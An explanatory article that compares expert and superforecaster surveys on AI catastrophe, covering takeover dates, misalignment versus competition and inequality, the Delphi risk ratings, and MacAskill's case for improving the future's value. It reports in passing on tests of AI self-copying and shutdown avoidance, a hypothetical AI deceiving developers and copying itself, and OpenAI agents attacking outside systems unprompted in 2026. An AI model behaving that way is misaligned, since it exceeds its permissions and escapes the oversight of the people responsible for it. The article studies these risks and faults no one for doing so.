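| Any of the bad outcomes | Before 3023 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

Including milder outcomes greatly reduced the ratio between the forecasts, but the gap in percentage points grew. Only the longer period brought the groups close by both measures. The sceptics put 12% on a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 and another 20% on one between 2200 and 3023. The worried experts put just 3% and 1% on those periods, because they expected the danger to come this century. (The sceptics' three figures add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

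The groups also had different outcomes in mind. These are some of the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| People misuse AI and average well-being falls below 4 | 4% | 2% |
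| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Nobody has developed powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The two groups' forecasts differed by less than a factor of ten for a halved population and for very low well-being caused by AI itself. Sceptics thought it more likely than the worried experts did that people would use AI to make life miserable. But extinction made up almost none of the sceptics' 7.6% total, compared with nearly half of the worried experts' 35%.

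This matters for expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction destroys the whole long-run future and the other bad outcomes destroy 5% of it on average, because people usually recover. The expected loss before 2100 would be about 0.4% of the future for the sceptics and 16% for the worried experts, a 38-fold difference. The two losses would be much closer if the milder outcomes were usually permanent. Low well-being and a smaller population may be temporary, so two people could agree on the 30% and still disagree greatly about how bad the future is likely to be.

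The two groups were also far apart on a separate question, whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median worried expert gave it 32%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### When AI would take over from humans

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 among worried experts and 2450 among sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

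The 405-year gap is surprising because both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median worried expert at 88%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that thinks better than people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

Sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay:

- The remaining 5% could include many important tasks, as with self-driving cars, which work well in most situations but struggle with rare ones.
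- Power over the physical world would need advances in robotics, which might take much longer than advances in thinking.
- AI might run out of useful training data.
- People might decide not to use the most powerful systems, or find them too expensive.

Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool, like the internet. Others expected people and AI to merge gradually, or civilisation to collapse and recover.

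Displacement isn't necessarily bad. People might choose to let wise AI systems make most decisions, and some participants said they wouldn't regard displacement as a harm. The dates are therefore forecasts of when humans would lose their leading role, whether by force, through gradual disempowerment or by choice.

### Misalignment and competition in the same answers

The participants did not compare misaligned AI with the harms of competition. The survey separated misuse, intentional harm by AI and accidents, but economic competition could contribute to all three. One example of an accident was profit-maximising AI systems that release so much carbon dioxide that most of the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A forecaster who feared Critch's automated companies would probably have put them here, together with misaligned systems that had nothing to do with markets. (Two later surveys had experts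 rate economic harms separately.)

The experiment's definitions exclude some of the worst futures in this debate. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects rated their lives 5 out of 10 would not be a bad outcome by these thresholds, and neither would a future in which people lived comfortably but had lost all influence. An AI takeover would not meet the main definition of existential catastrophe if the economy kept growing and a few million people survived. One AI safety researcher thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. The institute had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a good test for an unrecoverable dystopia.

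This affected at least one forecast. A worried expert lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, partly because they had come to think AI might take over without killing everyone, an outcome they gave about a 10% chance. They were not necessarily more hopeful about who would control the future.

The best evidence about competition comes from forecasts that depended on whether a particular event had happened by 2030. The median worried expert put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 40% if major powers had declared war on each other and fought for at least a year, and at 19% if they had not. The median was 9% if countries had enforced an agreement to stop AI research for at least six months, and 22% if they had not. The sceptics' answers hardly changed in either case.

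The worried experts' answers are consistent with the view that rivalry makes misaligned AI more likely. But they don't show that a pause would itself more than halve the risk, because countries that can agree on a pause are probably better at cooperating in other ways, and most participants seem to have taken this kind of indirect evidence into account.

The answers were also quick guesses, made in about ten minutes each. The researchers later asked for about an hour's thought on one question, about two AI accidents before 2030, the second deadlier than the first. The worried experts' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if this happened fell from 37% after ten minutes to 17% after an hour, which was lower than their estimate if no such accidents occurred.

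### Measuring what a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues hoped to find events before 2030 that would show which group was right about 2100. They and the participants collected about 250 ideas, turned 33 of the best into quick forecasting questions, and examined a few in more depth.

A question is useful only if its answer is uncertain and would change someone's mind. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030. If AI does show it, she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 15.7%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%. If she expected her forecast to rise on average, she should already have raised it.

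The researchers therefore measured how far her forecast would move in either direction. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the event by 2030, the question's value is

P(*C*) × D(P(*U* if *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* if not *C*), P(*U*))

where D measures the distance between a new forecast *q* and an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the forecast doesn't change. With logarithms to base 10, the question is worth 0.0045 to Alice. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the most she could learn. The best question gave the median worried expert 5.3% and the median sceptic 9.5%.

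Another measure was how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. The best question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would find that leading AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities.

Consider two participants with the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a worried expert.

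| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities and Yael gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap once the answer is known is therefore about 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2, or 21.7 points, only one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

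The question brings the two closer mainly because the answer will probably be no, which would reassure Yael a little. A yes would push them further apart. It would move sceptics in general more than Blake, raising their median from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes was very unlikely.

The effects were so small partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't logically expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The groups also trusted different people. The most informative question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for worried experts it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would ignore those researchers completely.

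Whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person's forecast in either group, although faster growth is often treated as an early sign of dangerous AI. Participants also disagreed about what worldwide growth above 15% a year would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, since it would require very powerful AI, while eight thought it would make one less likely, since people would have to be controlling that AI well.

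### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament's participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the AI test results that occurred, and the experts about 25%.

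This is a good reason to give less weight to superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to discount their extinction forecasts, because the sceptics also argued that killing everyone is hard and that people would respond to early dangers. Their error matters more for the wider set of bad outcomes, because they expected slow change and so placed much of that risk after 2100. If half of the 12% they gave to the following century belonged in this one, their forecast for bad outcomes before 2100 would rise from 7.6% to 13.6%.

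The question about dangerous abilities stays open until the end of 2030. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that the best systems' success rate on tasks needed for one of the three abilities, self-copying, had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. But those tests used simplified, controlled settings.

Events in 2026 came closer to meeting the terms of another question, on whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it sought power. Hacking without instructions counted as seeking power. Worried experts gave this a 30% chance by 2030 and sceptics 5%. OpenAI's agents did attack outside computer systems without being asked to, and the company later paused work on its most capable models, but it is debatable whether a temporary pause counts as disabling a system. Even a clear yes would have done little to resolve the disagreement,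 because the median sceptic had expected to raise their main forecast only to 0.2% in that case, and the median worried expert to 30%.

Sceptics have so far looked more realistic about politics. They gave a 10% chance that by 2030 the American government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while worried experts gave 80%. Congress had done little by the end of November 2026, though four years remain. Both groups thought it unlikely that an international agreement would enforce a six-month pause, and none has.

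In 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which more than 300 experts regularly answer questions about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. In the first published results, the average expert gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can do years of research in days or weeks. The institute didn't choose these experts for their disagreement, so their answers are a better guide to expert opinion than those of the 22 people in the 2023 experiment. Many of the questions will be settled within a few years, so the institute can check who has been accurate about AI in particular.

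## Two expert surveys that rate misalignment beside economic harms

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask its sceptics and worried experts about inequality, unemployment or concentrated power. Two larger surveys covered both such harms and misalignment. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern various dangers deserved. In late 2025, a group led by Alexander Saeri asked 272 specialists in AI risk how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Some economic and political harms scored at least as high as misalignment in both surveys. But the first survey didn't separate how likely a danger was from how bad it would be, and the second counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe.

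### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. In one question, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The survey gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect.

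The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and the average was 9%, down from 14% in 2022. One respondent in ten put the chance at 25% or more. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but many thought either extreme was possible. Nearly half of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance.

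Respondents also answered one of three questions about the chance that humans die out or suffer a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

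The last question is the closest to misalignment, but its answers are inconsistent with those to the first. Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each question, and naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because the median was at least 5% under every wording of the question. That is a fair point, but one change of wording still doubled the median.

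In another question, 1,345 of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information most often received "substantial" or "extreme" concern (86%), followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, each got 73%, and worsening economic inequality got 71%. The misalignment scenario, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals, ranked below all of these, although every scenario got more than 30%.

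More AI researchers were concerned about inequality and authoritarian rule than about misaligned goals. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might seem concerning because it would be especially disastrous, is especially likely, or both, and that the answers don't show which. Inequality may have ranked higher partly because it is already happening.

The researchers' expectations about AI behaviour may explain part of the ranking. They judged how likely some of the best systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to most arguments about AI takeover, was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 54% considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

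Respondents disagreed on whether AI should slow down. When asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to consider the risk of one project falling behind a rival.

Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and they were experts on AI rather than on forecasting. Grace and colleagues also warn that the wording of a question can have enormous effects on the answers. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

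These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, but those answers were also 21 months old when it published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

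### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing those of others and the reasons for them. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, participants needed two years of relevant work or at least three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

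The list of 24 risks came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The list ranges from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and misaligned AI. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years.

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as before and add no safeguards specifically for AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

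The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
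| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other columns covered infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, civil rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that helped run the study. A loss of $100 billion therefore counted as catastrophic even if nobody died.

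### The chances of catastrophe by 2030

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if there are no new safeguards. The table shows the average answers for the risks most relevant to comparing misalignment with competition, as well as a few others. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts in the field |
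|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 34 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% | 71 |
| Inequality and unemployment | between 11% and 19% | 11% | 66 |

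Two of the starting figures are calculated from the changes that Saeri and colleagues report. Misalignment fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. Inequality and unemployment was not among the largest falls, which were between 8 and 10 points, so it probably started no higher than 19%. The 17% for environmental harm comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, in the trade publication PPC Land.

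The figures for power centralisation, misalignment and competitive dynamics are within 1.4 points of each other, and the intervals are about ten points wide or more, so the study gives no reason to rank any of the three above the others. The intervals reflect only how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts tend to exaggerate, all the figures could be too high.

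The study's main ranking used a different measure, average severity, which multiplies each level (1 to 5) by its probability and adds the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% on the five levels, which has an average severity of 2.55. The five highest scores were 3.49 each for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons, 3.47 for power centralisation and 3.44 for false information. A difference of 0.05 on a five-point scale is too small to mean much.

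The average also understates the most extreme harms, because it treats every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people (level 3), while another has a 50% chance of doing nothing (level 1) and a 50% chance of killing 10 million people (level 5). Both average 3, although the second would kill 100,000 times as many people in expectation. Competitive dynamics could therefore tie with dangerous capabilities even though experts thought they were less likely to cause a catastrophe.

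### Would ordinary safeguards stop the race?

Experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%, by a little under half for misalignment, and by about 40% for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have fallen further than others because experts thought them easier to reduce, because people were already working on them, or because they started higher. A higher starting point can't explain the result for competitive dynamics, which started slightly below power centralisation but ended four points lower.

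The experts gave the 7% figure on the assumption that companies and governments make sensible efforts, so it is better understood as the danger that would remain if competitors were already taking more care. The experts didn't estimate how likely that was, and a race is dangerous largely because it discourages such efforts. These figures therefore may not mean that an AI race is one of the easier problems to solve.

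Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about incentives. The experts thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, while users and the public were the most vulnerable to them. A developer that slows down bears the losses, while others get most of the benefit.

The scenario's description was also very short, so each expert had to imagine the safeguards, which could have ranged from voluntary tests to strict laws in every major country. Saeri and colleagues kept the description brief because they feared that details, such as a share of national income to spend on safety, would influence the answers too much. They acknowledge that the brevity makes the two scenarios harder to compare.

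Power centralisation and inequality both stayed at 11%. One expert said that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so their power reinforces itself. Another thought inequality was too deeply entrenched in economic systems for safeguards to reduce it much. Drawing on the disempowerment paper, Saeri and colleagues add that better safety features in AI models won't solve problems caused by market structure and the distribution of income. They suggest competition policy and worker protections instead.

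### What the labels cover

"Competitive dynamics" covers only a race in which AI developers or states rush to build and use AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. It does not cover market competition in general, and it leaves out most of what Alexander and Hanson wrote about. An economy in which competition drives wages down to subsistence would belong under "inequality and unemployment", and also under "power centralisation" if it made a few owners very powerful. Two other categories cover the devaluation of human work and the loss of human control over decisions.

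Power centralisation is defined to include any concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, if it leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. That covers both a group of very rich shareholders and a dictator, so we can't infer from the 18% how likely the experts thought an AI-enabled coup was.

Because the race does much of its damage by leading to unsafe AI, the same disaster can count under both competitive dynamics and misalignment. Suppose an expert expects three kinds of catastrophe, no two of which can happen together:

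- A misaligned AI that a company released in a hurry: 15%.
- A misaligned AI that nobody rushed: 2%.
- A rushed system that fails for some other reason: 2%.

This expert would give 17% to misalignment and 17% to competitive dynamics, but the total chance of catastrophe would be 19%, not their sum, 34%. The equal scores wouldn't mean the race was dangerous independently of misalignment. Experts in the study did mention race pressure as a cause of the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, and they didn't estimate the chance that at least one would happen.

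Misalignment also overlaps with dangerous capabilities. The study defines dangerous capabilities as abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or some other failure. Its definition of misalignment includes AI that uses deception and similar abilities to seek power. An AI that deceived its developers and copied itself to other computers would fit both definitions.

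This makes it hard to tell how dangerous the experts thought misaligned AI was. If a third of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities came from misaligned systems, that would be about 7 percentage points. Those cases might already be part of the 17% for misalignment. If none of them were, the total for misaligned AI would be about 24%, well above the figure for competitive dynamics.

The experts also disagreed about whether AI could have goals of its own. Before the third round, they saw a summary of comments on misalignment. Some expected that by 2030 AI could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and could use those skills to mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others thought misalignment was implausible in systems like today's. One wrote that any harm would come from human values in the model, "not because AI has its own goals". All the experts answered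 before OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The financial threshold for a catastrophe (level 5) was much easier to reach than the death threshold. Level 5 started at $100 billion or 1 million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. Level 3 started at $1 million or one casualty, which implies a value ten times higher.

Governments use a much larger number when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. They base this "value of a statistical life" on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2023.

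At $13.2 million per life, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $13.2 trillion, 132 times the study's financial threshold of $100 billion. That threshold would equal about 7,600 deaths. This American figure for the value of a life may be too high for the world as a whole, but even a tenth of it would make a million deaths 13 times as bad as the financial loss at the same level.

Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, which would have valued a life at $10,000. They raised it after people who tested the survey said it was too low, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fell between levels 4 and 5.

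This matters most for economic harms. PPC Land quotes an expert who called the question "severely flawed" because it counted losses even if AI benefited society overall. If 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year each lost a year's work, the $10 million in damage would count as "substantial", the same level as up to 99 casualties. If 400,000 such workers were unemployed for five years, they would lose $100 billion, which would count as a catastrophe.

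That is a tiny share of the world's workforce. If the experts had all counted lost wages this way, they would probably have given inequality and unemployment a much higher chance of catastrophe than 19%. Some may not have counted lost wages as a "direct financial loss", or may have pictured something closer to economic collapse. The answers don't show which of these very different futures they had in mind.

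It is also hard to decide what to compare the harm with. One expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get. The formula causes some of those deaths only if the patients would otherwise have had something better. For automation, the equivalent question is whether to subtract the value of cheaper goods and new jobs from the wages people lose.

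The highest level had no upper limit, so an event that killed 1 million people counted the same as one that killed everyone. If 1% of misalignment catastrophes killed all 8 billion people and every other catastrophe killed 1 million, the 17% for misalignment would mean about 14 million expected deaths, while the 18% for power centralisation would mean 180,000.

The order could be reversed if the harms were measured by their effect on the long-run future. In this example, misalignment would have a 0.17% chance of causing extinction, which would destroy all of the future's value, so the expected loss would be 0.17%. If a tenth of the catastrophes from power centralisation were permanent dictatorships that destroyed half the future's value, their expected loss would be 0.9%, about five times as much. Saeri and colleagues accept that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million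 deaths than to 1 million. The scale had no separate category for harm to animals or AI systems.

The experts' estimates also stop in 2030. Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period so that experts could rely on already observable trends, but this leaves out later takeovers and most slow harms. The researchers suspect that experts could picture the thresholds more easily for attacks and weapons than for gradual social change, which may have distorted the comparison with economic harms.

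### Who answered, and how far to trust them

Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated misalignment and inequality. People often specialise in a danger because it worries them. If every expert gave their own field 20% and all the others 5%, the table would show 20% for every risk, and readers couldn't tell which was worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

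One question avoided this problem by asking all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them. The most common choices were:

- Weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8%.
- Power centralisation: 23.5%.
- Disinformation, surveillance and influence: 22.1%.
- Dangerous capabilities: 21.6%.
- Loss of a shared sense of reality: 21.6%.

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%. Power centralisation did well on both questions, so it is the social or economic harm with the most consistent support. Neither competitive dynamics nor misalignment reached the top five here. But like AI Impacts' question about concern, this one doesn't separate likelihood from severity.

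The answer format may also have pushed up the probabilities, because people who have to divide points among several options often spread them too evenly. An even split among five levels would put 20% on catastrophe. Even assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. That is hard to believe if a catastrophe means a million deaths or the breakdown of society, and some of the probability may come from experts leaving a few points in every box. The 17% for environmental harm, which comes from only 34 specialists, deserves similar caution.

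Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of what the experts believed, not as measured frequencies. They note that the participants were specialists without a proven record in forecasting, that some had nominated themselves, and that 79% came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record.

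Even so, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. Saeri and colleagues cite, among others, a framework for dams, whose failure can drown thousands of people. The comparison is reasonable if the experts were thinking of mass deaths, but less so if many were thinking of a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy.

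The 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but its definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues therefore consider its estimates hard to compare with their own. They say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms, and cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. Those thresholds imply a value of $200 million per life, 2,000 times the value implied by the Delphi scale, so similar probabilities could refer to very different events. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study in which experts would first agree on how to measure severity.

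## Extinction, a mediocre future or mass suffering: which is worst

The experts in the Delphi study could have agreed on every probability and still disagreed about which catastrophe was worst, because that depends on what makes a future good. Some philosophers think humanity has more to lose from a pleasant but mediocre future than from extinction. Others worry most about futures with so much suffering that extinction would have been better.

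### Survival multiplied by value

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares two ways of improving the long-run future: making humanity more likely to survive, and making the future better if it does. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the series for the research organisation Forethought, some of it with Fin Moorhouse.

"Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A best feasible future is defined as one better than 99.99% of the possibilities. Multiplying surviving by flourishing gives the expected value of the future. MacAskill illustrates this with numbers close to his own views.

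| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 10% | 0.08 | – |
| Nobody has to fear a catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Survivors achieve the best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

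If *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, the ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / (*F*(1 − *S*)), which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. MacAskill says the argument fails for people who think a catastrophe is very likely, but they have to be very pessimistic. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks there is about a 90% chance that a misaligned superintelligence wipes out all life this century unless governments enforce a moratorium. If he accepted the 10% figure for Flourishing, the two gains would be equal, at 0.09 each.

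This is close to a comparison between misaligned AI and unchecked competition, though the categories don't match exactly. An AI takeover counts as a failure to survive only if the resulting future has almost no value (between -0.1% and 0.1% of the best feasible future's value). If the AI built a future worth 5% of the best feasible one, humanity would have "survived" in this sense even if every human had died. Most subsistence economies and lasting dictatorships would also count as survival, so their harm would show up as low Flourishing.

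### Why a pleasant future might fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they have ended war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even this society could miss most of what was possible, in ways its citizens might never notice:

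- It might be far too small. A civilisation that filled a galaxy could contain billions of times as many good lives.
- It might treat conscious software as property. If it gave that software the vote instead, the software could soon outnumber humans and take control of society.
- It might misunderstand well-being. If only pleasure matters, a society devoted to friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have produced more pleasure. If friendship and achievement matter too, a universe of blissful machines is nearly worthless.

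They argue, without claiming to know the right answers, that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view and that people have usually been bad at noticing their own moral disasters. Most societies since the invention of farming have had some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong.

To show how one mistake could ruin an otherwise good future, they model its value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others scores about 0.48, so the average future achieves between 6% and 7% of that. With three factors, the average future would achieve about 15% of the value of a future at that percentile, and with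 ten about 2%. Nobody knows how many factors there are or whether value works this way.

The factors may also not be independent. In the comments on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he points out that a single decision-maker would tend to get them all right or all wrong. If each of five factors has a 10% chance of going very well, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000 when they are independent, but 1 in 10 when one ruler's judgement settles them all. This is a new argument for Alexander's single ruler, though MacAskill says he feels torn about it because he shares the usual preference for liberal, decentralised societies. The gamble looks attractive only if a 10% chance of near-perfection is worth a 90% chance of failure. It also assumes that a ruler who is wise about freedom would be wise about digital minds, and many admired historical figures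 were wise about one moral question and terrible about another.

### How much depends on the 10%

The factor of 36 comes almost entirely from the estimates. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range that its authors consider reasonable:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
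| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

They settle on a ratio of around 100. Forecasters have at least tried to estimate the chance of survival, but the figure for Flourishing depends on moral philosophy that a reader could reject.

A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. This makes low percentages hard to accept, because many people already living in the common-sense utopia would refuse that gamble, so they must value the utopia at more than 10%.

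If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, the utopia is worth much less than 10%. Civilisation could affect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, so a utopia around one of them would have less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the possible value. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill said that this conclusion "seems wild" and called it the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism.

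One reply is that there is a limit to how good a future can be. If the common-sense utopia is already close to that limit, a mostly good future is much easier to reach. Flourishing might then be 80%, and if Surviving is also 80%, the two gains would be equal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views on which value has a limit are demanding too. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits, and the common-sense utopia, which fills one solar system, gets at least halfway to the limit for good things. If bad things count as much as good ones, one solar system full of them would get at least halfway to the limit for bad things. A civilisation that filled the universe with good things but left that much misery somewhere would then lose at least half its value.

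They find only one kind of view that is easy to satisfy, which subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit to what is left. But under this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things would be as worthless as extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it nearly ideal.

That is a difficulty for anyone who wants a consistent formula, but it doesn't establish the 10%. Lukas Gloor, who also took part in the debate Tremlett hosted, liked the common-sense utopia because it would let people alive now go on living, and many of them don't want anything that requires a galaxy's resources. He didn't think the interests of possible future beings should completely outweigh this. Someone can hold that view without a formula for the value of the universe.

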